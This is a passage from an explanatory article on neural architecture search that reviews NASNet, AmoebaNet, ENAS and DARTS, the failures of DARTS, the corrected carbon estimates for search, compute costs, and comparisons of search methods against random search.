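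The best formula reached a test perplexity of 62.4, which was 3.6 lower than the 66.0 of the best earlier network in the paper, a recurrent highway network. The abstract reports this improvement, but the winning network had 54 million weights and the highway network had 24 million. With 25 million weights, the new formula scored 64.0, a gain of 2.0 at nearly equal size. The new formula also ran more than twice as fast as the highway network, which repeats its calculation ten times for each word.

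A grid search followed here too, over the learning rate, starting weights, dropout rates and learning-rate schedule. *Revisiting Activation Regularization for Language RNNs* (2017) objected that Zoph and Le had not compared their formula with an LSTM tuned in the same way, and suggested that the tuning might account for much of the improvement. When Melis and colleagues later tuned both designs equally, the LSTM performed slightly better.

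Zoph and Le ran two comparisons whose results are harder to explain by tuning. For predicting Penn Treebank one character at a time, they trained an LSTM with the same set-up and number of weights, and the new formula did a little better, at 1.228 bits per character against 1.243. They also put the formula into Google's translation system, whose settings Google had tuned for LSTMs, and adjusted only its size to keep the amount of computation equal. The system's score on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, rose by 0.5, which they admitted was not a huge improvement. The search had probably found a formula about as good as an LSTM, a respectable result for a program choosing among additions, multiplications and four functions. The first few steps of the formula looked a lot like an LSTM's.

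### Searching for a cell

ImageNet is far bigger than CIFAR-10, and the images these networks process from it have about a hundred times as many pixels. Training thousands of candidate networks on ImageNet would have taken too much computation even for Google. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues instead searched on CIFAR-10 and transferred the result to ImageNet. CIFAR-10 served as a proxy task, a smaller task that stands in for the real one during the search.

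A whole network is hard to transfer from small pictures to larger ones because its depth and layer sizes suit the small ones. The best human designs of the time consisted largely of one small pattern of layers, repeated many times. Zoph and colleagues searched only for this pattern, which they called a cell, and stacked copies of it into a network of whatever size the task needed. The copies share a layout, but each has its own weights.

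The search designed two cells. A normal cell keeps the height and width of its input, and a reduction cell halves both. People chose the order of the cells: N normal cells, a reduction cell, another N normal cells, and so on. To go from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, an engineer adds reduction cells because ImageNet's images are larger, then sets N and the number of filters to suit the available computation.

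Each cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it and contains five blocks. The controller builds a block in five steps:

1. Pick an input, which can be either of the two earlier cells' outputs or the output of any block already in this cell.
2. Pick another input from the same list.
3. Pick an operation to apply to the first input.
4. Pick an operation to apply to the other one.
5. Add the two results together, or place them side by side.

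The search could choose from 13 operations, including several sizes of convolution and pooling, and passing the input on unchanged. The cell ends by joining the outputs of any blocks that no other block has used. Designing two cells of five blocks each takes 50 choices, however deep the final network is. Designing a 15-layer network in the first search took 150 choices, including those about skip connections.

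The space is still enormous. Counting every possible sequence of choices gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ versions of each cell and 5 × 10³⁶ pairs. Many of these are the same pair described in a different order, which may be why published counts vary so much. *Progressive Neural Architecture Search* (Liu, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) puts the figure at 10²⁸, and the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) puts it at 10³⁵.

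Zoph and colleagues kept the controller but replaced REINFORCE with a newer learning rule, proximal policy optimization, which they found faster and more stable. The search took four days and trained 20,000 child networks for 20 epochs each, with only two normal cells per stack. Because results from such short runs can be misleading, they fully trained the top 250 before choosing the best one. They named the resulting family of networks NASNet.

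On CIFAR-10, the largest NASNet had an average error of 2.40 percent over five runs, and the best human-designed network had 2.56 percent. Both were trained with cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. Without cutout, the human-designed network had the lower error, at 2.86 percent against 2.97. Because the ranking depended on the training method, these results are weak evidence that either architecture is better.

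The ImageNet results were stronger. NASNet classified 82.7 percent of the test pictures correctly with its first guess among 1,000 categories, compared with 81.5 percent for DPN-131, the best published human design. SENet, a newer human design not yet formally published, also reached 82.7 percent, but NASNet used 44 percent less computation per picture. NASNet's advantage was clearest among networks small enough to run on a phone. It scored 74.0 percent there, compared with 70.9 for ShuffleNet and 70.6 for MobileNet, two human designs that needed about as much computation.

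### Evolution in place of the controller

Evolutionary search is much older than the controller. According to White and colleagues, one of the first attempts at architecture search, in 1989, used it. But the image networks that evolution produced had never matched the best human ones. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, set out to change that by running evolution in the NASNet search space, with one alteration to the usual method. Their procedure fits in a few lines:

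1. Train 100 random architectures. These form the population.
2. Draw 25 members of the population at random, and take the one with the highest validation accuracy as the parent.
3. Copy the parent and make one random change, which either swaps an operation for another or connects a block to a different input.
4. Train the new architecture and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest member of the population, however accurate it is.
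6. Go back to step 2 until the search has trained 20,000 networks, then return the most accurate of them all, including those it removed along the way.

The improvement comes from step 2, since every change is random and nothing learns in the way the controller does. The best member of the population has about a 22 percent chance of being among the 25 draws, so if it stayed the best for its whole life of 100 rounds, it would have about 22 children. A larger sample would favour the best member more strongly, and a sample of one would make the choice of parent random.

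Step 5 is the change from earlier evolutionary searches, which had usually removed a poor performer instead. Training involves chance, so a mediocre architecture sometimes gets a high score. If the search removes only low scorers, that lucky network can stay for the whole experiment and produce many mediocre descendants. When the search removes each network after 100 rounds, an architecture can survive only through children that inherit it, and each child has to be trained anew. An architecture that was merely lucky soon gets an ordinary score and disappears.

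Real and colleagues offered this explanation as speculation, then tested it on an artificial problem. They replaced networks with strings of zeros and ones and scored each string by its share of zeros, plus random noise about as large as they had seen in real training. The two removal rules did about equally well on short strings, but removing the oldest was clearly better on long ones. Removing the oldest also gave significantly higher accuracy in four out of five settings in small experiments with real networks. The exception was a set of very short runs on a grey-scale version of ImageNet.

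They also compared evolution with the controller, running each five times with the same search space, training code and number of trials. They had tuned both methods first, so the comparison was reasonably fair. Evolution improved faster at the start and ended at about the same accuracy, with networks that needed less computation. It was also much easier to program, which left little reason to use a controller. White and colleagues report that reinforcement learning later fell out of favour for architecture search.

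The best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, went to ImageNet in the same way as NASNet. The table shows both beside the leading human designs.

| Network | Designer | Weights | Multiplications per picture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyNet | People | 92.0 million | 34.7 billion | 81.3% |
| DPN-131 | People | 79.5 million | 32.0 billion | 81.5% |
| SENet | People | 145.8 million | 42.3 billion | 82.7% |
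| NASNet-A | Controller | 88.9 million | 23.8 billion | 82.7% |
| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution | 86.7 million | 23.1 billion | 82.8% |
| AmoebaNet-A, enlarged | Evolution | 469 million | 104 billion | 83.9% |

Real and colleagues announced that an evolved network had surpassed human designs for the first time. They left SENet out of their table because its inventors had tested it on a different version of the ImageNet data. If SENet's figure is comparable, AmoebaNet-A leads it by only 0.1 points at normal size, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AmoebaNet-A did set a record of 83.9 percent, but Real and colleagues got it by adding filters until they ran out of memory. Nobody had enlarged SENet or DPN-131 to 469 million weights, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the architecture and how much from its size. The better argument for both searched networks is that they equalled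 the best human design with little more than half the computation.

### What people still decided

People did a lot of work before and after each of these searches, so Zoph and Le's claim that their search could design good models "from scratch" is hard to defend.

| Search | What people chose beforehand | What people did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, image networks | Filter options, the schedule for adding layers, the position of pooling layers, the grouping of layers in threes | Ran a grid search over four training settings, added 40 filters to each layer |
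| NASNet | The 13 operations, the number of blocks, the two kinds of cell and how to stack them | Set the number of cells and filters, invented a new form of dropout for the final training |
| AmoebaNet-A | The cell search space, the two kinds of random change, the population and sample sizes | Set the number of cells and filters |

The new form of dropout switches off whole paths through a cell, more often as training goes on. Zoph and colleagues said it significantly improved the results, though Real and colleagues put its contribution on ImageNet at only 0.3 points.

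People also made many smaller decisions that were not left to the search, including how to revise the search space based on earlier results. Zoph and colleagues chose the 13 operations because they were common in published networks, and ran small searches first to find out what sort of search space worked. They noticed that applying certain convolutions twice in a row gave better results, so they built that into the space. Liu and colleagues later saw that some of the operations never appeared in the NASNet search's results, so they cut the list from 13 to eight. They dropped the option of placing two results side by side within a block for the same reason.

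Xie, Kirillov and colleagues made the most thorough version of this criticism in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* (2019). They listed the rules that the controller could not change: a cell always takes its input from the two cells before it, each of its five blocks combines exactly two inputs, and the cell always joins the leftover outputs at the end. The search therefore could not produce a block with three inputs, however good it might be. In their view, people had moved from designing networks to designing the rules that generate them, so machine learning had not been automated.

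These searches did not design networks from scratch, but moving the human work from designing networks to setting the rules of the search can still save labour if many searches use the same rules. Real and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, among others, reused the NASNet search space, and nobody designed the winning cells by hand. The saving depends on how many problems one space can serve. White and colleagues observe that most popular spaces suit a single kind of task and borrow heavily from the best human designs for it. An engineer can loosen the rules and leave more to the software, but then the search takes longer. Tighter rules make it easier to find a good network but less likely that the network will be truly new. The cell searches used fairly tight rules, recombining operations that people had invented inside a layout copied from the best human-designed networks.

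Real and colleagues found that their evolved cells tended to have many separate branches meeting at the output, far more than random cells do. To test whether the branches mattered, they trained networks with different numbers of them and found that accuracy rose with the number. The human designers of an earlier network, ResNeXt, had already discovered this.

Researchers also used a search's history to improve a network by hand. They identified the random changes that were still raising accuracy late in one evolutionary run, made more changes of the same kind themselves, and adjusted the result to train faster. The network, AmoebaNet-D, won a Stanford competition to reach a set accuracy on ImageNet at the lowest training cost. It cost $49.30 to train, 16 percent less than the runner-up, a version of the human-designed ResNet.

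## What the searches cost, and how the cost was cut

Nearly all the cost of an architecture search comes from training and scoring candidates, so

search cost ≈ number of candidates × cost of evaluating one candidate.

Researchers usually measure a search's computing time in GPU-days. A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day, whatever its model, so it represents more computation on a newer chip than on an older one.

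Zoph and Le wrote that their first search ran on 800 GPUs at once but didn't say for how long, and later accounts range from two to four weeks. The best evidence comes from two later papers they co-wrote. The NASNet paper, by Zoph and colleagues, gives 28 days, and *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) gives 21 to 28. With 800 GPUs, the search therefore took between 16,800 and 22,400 GPU-days. The NASNet paper mistakenly prints the larger number as "GPU-hours".

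The table compares this search with four later ones. Pham and colleagues introduced ENAS, and Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, introduced the method of that name. (This is Hanxiao Liu, not the Chenxi Liu of the progressive search.)

| Search | Hardware | Time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, image networks | 800 Nvidia K40s | 21–28 days | 16,800–22,400 |
| NASNet | 500 Nvidia P100s | 4 days | 2,000 |
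| AmoebaNet-A | 450 Nvidia K40s | about 7 days | 3,150 |
| ENAS, cells | 1 Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti | 11.5 hours | about 0.5 |
| DARTS, simpler version | Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti | four runs | 1.5 |
| DARTS, full version | Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti | four runs of a day each | 4 |

Pham and colleagues put the cost of NASNet's search slightly lower, at 450 GPUs for three to four days, or at most 1,800 GPU-days. The K40 is two generations older than the other chips, so AmoebaNet's cost looks higher relative to NASNet's than it was.

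All these figures cover only the search. For Zoph and Le, that excludes the grid search over training settings, the final training, and the separate search on Penn Treebank, which Liu and colleagues list at 10,000 CPU-days. For NASNet, it excludes the full training of 250 finalists. Zoph and colleagues also must have run at least three searches, since they took their three published designs from "the best three searches".

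The gap is widest for AmoebaNet. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with each run using 450 GPUs for about a week. The fifteen runs took about 47,250 GPU-days, or 129 years on a single GPU, not counting the runs they used to tune the two learning methods. If they chose AmoebaNet-A from all five evolutionary runs, finding it took about 15,750 GPU-days rather than the 3,150 of a single run.

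Liu and colleagues disclosed more of the computation they used outside the search. Choosing among the results of their four runs took another GPU-day, and training the winner took 1.5, for a total of 6.5 including the search. Training it ten times to get a reliable average took 15 GPU-days, nearly four times as much as the search, and training an ImageNet version took 12 more.

### Sharing weights

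If Zoph and Le's 28-day search trained only the 12,800 networks they reported, each network took about 42 GPU-hours. NASNet's search trained 20,000 networks but used only 2.4 GPU-hours on each, because the networks were smaller, trained more briefly and ran on faster chips.

Pham and colleagues noticed that these searches trained each network for hours, recorded its accuracy and then threw its weights away. Their method, ENAS, keeps the weights and makes all the candidates share them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Neural Architecture Search* (2020) credits them with being the first to explicitly propose such sharing for architecture search. ENAS produced the thousandfold saving that Thomas contrasted with Dean's call for more computation.

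ENAS starts from one large network that contains every option in the search space, and each candidate is a part of it. In the search for a Penn Treebank formula, the large network has 12 nodes. Each node after the first takes the output of one earlier node, multiplies it by a table of weights and applies one of four functions. The 12 nodes form 66 pairs, each with its own weights. Choosing an earlier node and a function for each node gives about 10¹⁵ possible candidates, all sharing the same 66 sets of weights.

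The search alternates between two phases:

1. The controller stays fixed while the shared weights train for one pass through the training data. For each small batch of examples, the controller draws a new candidate, and the software adjusts the weights that this candidate uses.
2. The shared weights stay fixed while the controller trains, typically for 2,000 steps. It draws candidates, the software scores each on a batch of validation examples using the shared weights as they are, and REINFORCE updates the controller.

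At the end of the search, the controller samples several designs. The software scores each on a single validation batch and trains the best one from scratch.

With shared weights, evaluating a candidate takes one quick run over a batch of images instead of hours of training. On CIFAR-10, the shared weights trained for 310 passes through the data, about the combined total for six of the 12,800 candidates in Zoph and Le's search.

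In a search over whole image networks, ENAS took about seven hours to find a design with a 4.23 percent error rate. Zoph and Le's best design, before they widened it by hand, had a 4.47 percent error rate but used a third as many weights. Pham and colleagues reported that ENAS reduced GPU time more than 50,000-fold. In the search for cells, ENAS reached 2.89 percent error, compared with NASNet's 2.65 percent, using about one four-thousandth of the GPU-days. Both reductions are larger than the "1000x" in Pham and colleagues' abstract.

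They attributed the remaining gap to not having trained many of the controller's designs fully and kept the best. Liu and colleagues tried something similar by running ENAS eight times, training each resulting cell briefly and keeping the best, but its error was still 2.91 percent. They also retrained NASNet's cell with their own code and got 2.83 percent instead of 2.65, so at least part of NASNet's lead probably came from how Google had trained the final network.

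*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) lists two problems with sharing weights: the procedure is not guaranteed to converge, and no single architecture can reach its best performance with weights that must also serve all the others. The second problem would matter little if every candidate lost about the same amount of performance, since the search only needs to rank them correctly. The comparisons with random search address how well shared weights do that.

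### Replacing the controller with a slope

ENAS still used a controller that learned by trial and error, for want of a slope to follow. DARTS, short for differentiable architecture search, creates a slope by putting off the choice between operations. During the search, each connection in the cell applies every allowed operation at once and adds up the results in adjustable proportions:

ō(x) = Σₒ pₒ · o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′).

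Here x is the input, o is one of the operations, and αₒ is a number that sets the operation's share pₒ. A softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1. If a connection has three operations with α values of 1, 0.5 and 0, their shares are about 51, 31 and 19 percent. Raising the first α slightly gives the first operation a little more influence, and ordinary training can calculate whether that would reduce the error.

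Liu and colleagues' image cell has 14 possible connections and eight operations, one of which outputs only zeros and stands for no connection. That makes 112 α values, or 224 for the normal and reduction cells together. The search has to find good values for these and for the weights inside the operations.

Each depends on the other, so the problem has two levels:

minimize L_val(w*(α), α) over α,

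where w*(α) = argmin L_train(w, α) over w.

L_train and L_val are the errors on the training and validation data. The second line finds the best weights w* for a given architecture α, and the first finds the architecture that does best on validation data with those weights. Solving this exactly would mean training the network fully for every small change to α. DARTS instead guesses where training would lead by taking a single step,

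w*(α) ≈ w − ξ · ∇L_train(w, α),

where ∇ denotes the slope with respect to the weights and ξ is the size of the step. It then alternates, adjusting α on validation data and w on training data. The simpler version sets ξ to zero, which treats the current weights as if they were already the best.

Liu and colleagues included a small example in which α and w are single numbers, L_train = w² − 2αw + α² and L_val = αw − 2α + 1. The training error is lowest when w = α. Substituting that into the validation error gives (α − 1)², which is lowest at α = 1. With ξ at zero, DARTS does not account for how w changes with α, and settles at α = 2, where the validation error is 1 instead of 0. With ξ at 0.5, it reaches α = 1. The full version also did better on CIFAR-10, though by a smaller margin, with a cell that had an error of 2.76 percent, compared with 3.00 percent for the simpler version's.

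Fitting α and w on separate data also mattered. When Liu and colleagues fitted them together on all the data, the error rose to 3.56 percent with one procedure and 4.16 percent with another. They suspected that the architecture had overfitted the training data, much as hyperparameters would if tuned on it.

When the search ends, the software turns the mixture into an ordinary network. For each of the cell's four inner nodes, it keeps the two incoming connections with the strongest operations, not counting the zero operation, and it keeps only the strongest operation on each of those connections. In the example above, an operation with a 51 percent share would become the only one on its connection. The software then discards the weights and trains the new network from scratch.

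Running every operation on every connection takes a lot of memory, so DARTS also needed a proxy. It searched with a stack of eight narrow cells that fitted on one GPU, then built the final network from 20 wider ones. When Liu and colleagues searched with 20 cells, they had to make the cells even narrower. That search took twice as much compute and gave a slightly worse result.

The final DARTS cell did about as well on CIFAR-10 as NASNet's when both were trained with the same code, and finding it took a five-hundredth of the compute. On ImageNet, a phone-sized network built from the cell classified 73.3 percent of images correctly, compared with 74.0 percent for NASNet-A and 75.7 percent for the best AmoebaNet. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still presents DARTS as the method that dealt with the amount of compute searches needed.

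### How DARTS fails

DARTS often failed when other researchers changed the search space. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) tested it on four smaller spaces, using Liu and colleagues' settings. Three were subsets of the original space and should have been easier to search, but in those DARTS filled almost the whole cell with skip connections, which have no weights to train. In the fourth, each connection could have either a convolution or random noise, which destroys the signal. DARTS picked noise for five of the normal cell's eight operations.

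The table gives average test errors on CIFAR-10 over three runs. The last column shows DARTS with a remedy described below.

| Operations allowed on each connection | DARTS | DARTS stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Two, chosen beforehand as the most promising | 4.66% | 3.05% |
| Convolution or skip connection | 4.42% | 3.41% |
| Convolution, skip connection or zero | 4.12% | 3.71% |
| Convolution or noise | 6.95% | 4.17% |

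The failures were sometimes much worse on other data. In the first search space, the average error on a set of house-number photographs was 9.88 percent without the remedy and 2.80 percent with it.

Zela and colleagues then built a search space of only 81 designs and trained all of them beforehand, so they knew which was best. DARTS came close to the best design, then moved away from it after about 40 passes through the data. The mixed network's validation error did not rise as this happened, so a user monitoring that error would not have noticed the problem.

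"Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search" offers an explanation based on the final rounding, which replaces the weighted mixture of operations with a single choice. It uses λ, the largest curvature of the validation error in any direction as the mixture weights α change. If rounding moves the design a distance d from a minimum, the error rises by up to roughly ½λd². The rounded design is therefore nearly as good as the mixture when λ is small, but can be far worse when λ is large. Across 24 designs from one search space, λ and the final test error had a correlation of 0.87, and designs with low curvature never lost much accuracy in the rounding.

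This explains why good mixtures turn into bad networks, but not why skip connections in particular take over. They probably do so partly because a skip connection is useful from the first step, while a convolution is useless until its weights have trained. This can't explain the noise, which is never useful.

The remedy was to track λ, stop the search once λ had risen by more than a third over five passes, and return the design from before the rise. Early stopping improved the average in every setting and shortened the search, but it didn't make DARTS fully reliable. In the third space, the errors still had a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points over three runs. Three years later, *Λ-DARTS* (2022) proposed another remedy for what it called performance collapse.

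### The carbon dispute

The best-known estimate of the carbon emissions from architecture search is wrong. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated that one search had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about five times their figure of 126,000 pounds for an average car over its lifetime, including fuel.

Google had run the search, which produced the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. It reported 979 million training steps in total. Strubell and colleagues had no access to Google's machines, so they calculated how long those steps would take on hardware with known power use. Training the large version of the Transformer for 300,000 steps took 84 hours on a machine with eight P100 GPUs, so 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours. To estimate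 emissions, they multiplied this by the machine's measured power (1,515 watts), by 1.58 for cooling and other overheads in an average data centre, and by the US average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. The corrections multiply together:

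| Correction | Reduction | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | | 284 tonnes |
| The search trained the smaller, "base" Transformer | 2.3 times | 122 tonnes |
| Each step used 4,096 units of text, not 32,768 | 8 times | 15.2 tonnes |
| Google's own TPU v2 chips did more work per unit of energy | 3.3 times | 4.6 tonnes |
| Google's data centre had an overhead of 1.10, not 1.58 | 1.4 times | 3.2 tonnes |

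The first two corrections, which together account for a factor of 18.7, concern the proxy task. Google had searched with a small model and small batches, then enlarged the best designs, while Strubell and colleagues assumed full-size training throughout. The other two corrections reflect efficient equipment. None of the reduction came from clean electricity, since the Georgia grid that powered the search was about as carbon-intensive as the American average and the 3.2 tonnes includes no credit for renewable energy.

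Patterson's team included the researchers who had run the search, and outsiders could not repeat the team's power measurements. But the largest correction does not depend on inside information, because Google's original paper described the proxy, although Patterson and colleagues conceded that the details were scattered over several subsections. Strubell and colleagues had calculated the time on Google's chips nearly correctly, at 32,623 hours, using the speed of the base model. They switched to the large model only when they converted to P100s. That mistake accounts for most of the difference between their two cost estimates, which were $44,055 to $146,848 on Google's chips and $942,973 to $3.2 million on P100s. They gave no emissions for the cheaper version because Google had not published its chips' power use.

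Newspapers made a further error by presenting the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training one model. Strubell and colleagues estimated only 192 pounds for training the large Transformer once. Researchers normally run a search once for each type of problem, and many people can reuse the result. Patterson and colleagues calculated that using the Evolved Transformer in a single Google chatbot, Meena, had saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search emitted.

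Much of the original concern still held after the correction. Strubell and colleagues were wrong about this search, but within a year single training runs were emitting more than their mistaken figure. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, had emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice that figure.

They had also pointed out that a final training run is a small part of the cost of research, and records from one of their own projects illustrated this. Developing a language-analysis model had taken 4,789 training jobs over six months, a total of 9,998 GPU-days. Renting GPUs would cost $52 to $175 to train the model once and $103,000 to $350,000 for the whole project. Patterson and colleagues agreed that papers rarely, if ever, report the full cost of development. Their own figure of 3.2 tonnes covers one successful search and excludes the emissions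 from making the chips.

Patterson and colleagues also counted the arithmetic operations in the Evolved Transformer search, which makes it easier to compare with later work on different chips. The search used 2.9 × 10²¹ operations, while GPT-3's training used 3.1 × 10²³, about 100 times as many. California's SB 53, a 2025 law aimed at the developers of the largest AI models, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 34,000 times as many as the search used. Zoph and Le's search was probably not much bigger. Its 22,400 GPU-days could not have exceeded about 10²² operations, because a K40 performs at most about 5 trillion per second. That is a ten-thousandth of the California threshold, so the search that seemed extravagant in 2016 would be a small experiment for a company training models of that size in 2025 or 2026.

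### Who could afford to check

These were very large sums for a university in 2018. One NASNet search would have cost between about $21,000 and $70,000 at the P100 prices that Strubell and colleagues collected. DARTS, including selection and final training, would have cost about $70 to $230 at the same rates. Strubell and colleagues also noted that a laboratory could buy a server with eight GTX 1080 Ti cards for about $20,000. That server could finish the four DARTS searches in a day, but a NASNet search would take roughly eight months. Real and colleagues' fifteen runs would take more than five years, even if each card did the work of three K40s.

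Strubell and colleagues worried that researchers with good ideas and little money would have to work on something else, and they asked governments to fund shared computers for academics. Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, agreed that expensive training kept many people from doing this kind of research.

The expense also limited what outsiders could verify. Google published its best designs, so anyone with a GPU could retrain them, as Liu and colleagues did with NASNet's cell. But retraining tests only the published design. Someone has to repeat the search several times, preferably on problems its inventors didn't choose, to find out whether it reliably produces good designs or Google had picked a lucky run.

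Outside researchers could test the reliability of DARTS by running it many times. To compare DARTS with and without early stopping, Zela and colleagues, most of them at the University of Freiburg, ran the standard version 36 times, three times for each combination of four search spaces and three datasets. At NASNet's 2,000 GPU-days per search, 36 searches would have taken 72,000 GPU-days. They published the failures fifteen months after DARTS appeared. Hardly anyone outside Google could have tested the searches of 2016 and 2017 in this way, so the lack of similar reports about them is weak evidence that they were more reliable.

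## Comparisons with random search, and what explains them

The obvious way to test a search strategy is to compare it with random search in the same search space. Random search ignores earlier results, so if both methods judge candidates in the same way and use the same amount of computation, any advantage over it comes from the strategy. Before 2019 researchers rarely ran this test properly. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, pointed out that Pham and colleagues had compared ENAS with a single random design, and Liu and colleagues had compared DARTS with eight random designs on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10. By then a search took a few GPU-days instead of thousands, and three groups ran fairer comparisons that year.

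### Two serious random searches

Li and Talwalkar, at Carnegie Mellon University, regarded architecture search as hyperparameter tuning with unusual hyperparameters. Researchers who worked on tuning already knew that random search was hard to beat, so Li and Talwalkar tested two random methods in the search spaces DARTS had used.

One random-search baseline was ASHA, which stops weak designs early. It trained every random design for one epoch, then trained the best quarter at each stage four times as long, up to 300 epochs. ASHA tried more than 300 designs on Penn Treebank and more than 700 on CIFAR-10 in about the GPU time that DARTS needed.

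The other method was essentially ENAS without its controller. The software trained the shared weights on randomly chosen designs, used the finished weights to score thousands of new random designs (2,000 on Penn Treebank), and kept the best. Li and Talwalkar ran this search four times, trained the four winners from scratch, and fully evaluated the best one, as Liu and colleagues had done with DARTS. Fully training one design on Penn Treebank takes about half a GPU-day, whereas ASHA took nine minutes per design and the search with shared weights took about 12 seconds.

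| Method, Penn Treebank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| LSTM with an improved output layer, designed by people | 54.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 |
| DARTS, published | 55.7 |
| DARTS, Li and Talwalkar's rerun | 55.9 |
| ENAS, published | 56.3 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights, new seeds | 56.5 |
| ENAS's design, trained with DARTS's code | 58.6 |
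| Liu and colleagues' best of eight random designs | 59.4 |

Random search with early stopping came within 0.1 of ENAS's published figure, which Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce from the code Pham and colleagues released. Random search with shared weights beat every earlier architecture search on this dataset, including DARTS. But when Li and Talwalkar repeated the whole experiment with new seeds (the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices), perplexity worsened from 55.5 to 56.5. That difference is five times the first run's lead over DARTS, so the table can't show which method is better.

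The best network in the table is an LSTM whose designers had changed its output layer, which turns the network's memory into predictions of the next word. None of these searches could have made that change, because the search space covered only the recurrent cell. Li and Talwalkar thought their cell would also improve with the new output layer, but they left it out to keep the comparison with ENAS and DARTS fair.

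On CIFAR-10 DARTS kept a small lead.

| Method, CIFAR-10 | Average test error | Best training run |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, published | 2.76% | |
| DARTS, Li and Talwalkar's rerun | 2.78% | 2.62% |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 2.71% |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 2.85% |
| ENAS, published | | 2.89% |
| Liu and colleagues' best of 24 random designs | 3.29% | |

Early-stopped random search had an error of 2.85 percent, against 2.89 for ENAS, but both figures are best results, and the random design averaged 3.03 percent over ten trainings. Li and Talwalkar also ran random search with shared weights five more times. The winners of the six runs averaged 2.92 percent, with a range of 2.85 to 3.00, so DARTS's advantage was about 0.14 points, or 14 test images. Liu and colleagues had reported that DARTS led their own random baseline by 0.53 points. Most of that lead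 came from the weakness of the baseline.

Random search with shared weights also benefited from some tuning, since Li and Talwalkar tried five configurations of it on CIFAR-10. Its four winning architectures averaged 3.45 percent error with DARTS's settings, and 3.03 percent with longer training and a wider shared network. ASHA is the cleaner baseline because it did nearly as well with its default settings.

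### Searches against a single random draw

In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Yu, Sciuto and colleagues compared search methods with a much weaker baseline, a single design drawn at random without any search. They ran ENAS, DARTS and NAO ten times each with different seeds. NAO trains a separate network to predict how good a design will be. They also drew ten random designs, then trained all the resulting designs for the same length of time. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

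| Source of the design | Penn Treebank, validation perplexity | CIFAR-10, error |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 3.21% ± 0.11 |
| DARTS | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 3.38% ± 0.23 |
| NAO | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 3.14% ± 0.17 |
| One random draw | 60.13 ± 0.65 | 3.56% ± 0.19 |

On Penn Treebank, the searches produced no measurable improvement over random designs. The random designs performed better on average than those from DARTS and NAO, and their performance varied much less than that of designs from any of the searches. The best single design in the experiment was also random, and it reached a perplexity of 55.93 with longer training.

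Yu and colleagues concluded that none of the searches significantly outperformed random sampling, but their own statistics don't support that for CIFAR-10. ENAS and NAO beat random sampling on that dataset by 0.35 and 0.42 points, and by the paper's significance tests, gaps that large would occur at most 1 percent of the time if there were no real difference. DARTS's lead of 0.18 points could easily have been chance, and BayesNAS, another method they tested, did worse than random. On this evidence, two searches gave a real but small improvement on images, and none gave any on text.

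These results could mean either that nearly all the designs in the space are about equally good, or that much better ones exist and the searches miss them. To find out which, Yu and colleagues tested the searches on spaces where they knew the quality of every design. They made one of these spaces themselves by shrinking the recurrent search space to 32 designs and training each ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. None of the searches found the best of the 32, and DARTS never found any of the top five.

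The image comparison used NAS-Bench-101, a public table of results for 423,624 small networks. Their average accuracy is 90.93 percent, and the best network reaches 95.06 percent. The best design that NAO found in ten searches was 93.33 percent accurate, and DARTS and ENAS did worse.

| Method | Best accuracy in ten searches | True rank of that design | Chance of beating the best of ten random draws |
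|---|---|---|---|
| NAO | 93.33% | 19,552 | 62% |
| DARTS | 93.02% | 57,079 | 24% |
| ENAS | 92.54% | 96,939 | 7% |

The last column is calculated from the ranks. About 4.6 percent of the designs are better than NAO's best, so the probability that ten random draws all miss them is 0.954¹⁰, or about 62 percent. Even NAO's result was partly misleading, because its final choice always came from the random designs it started with. The space contained better networks that the searches failed to find.

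### How badly shared weights ranked designs

Yu and colleagues traced the failure to weight sharing. If shared weights produce the wrong ranking of candidates, a search strategy that learns from that ranking will favor the wrong architectures.

They measured the agreement between the two orders with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. Across ten runs on the 32 recurrent designs, the average τ was −0.004, so ranking pairs of designs with shared weights was no better than chance. On NAS-Bench-101 the average was 0.195, so about 60 percent of pairs were in the right order. In smaller versions of that space, where fewer designs share the same weights, τ reached 0.441.

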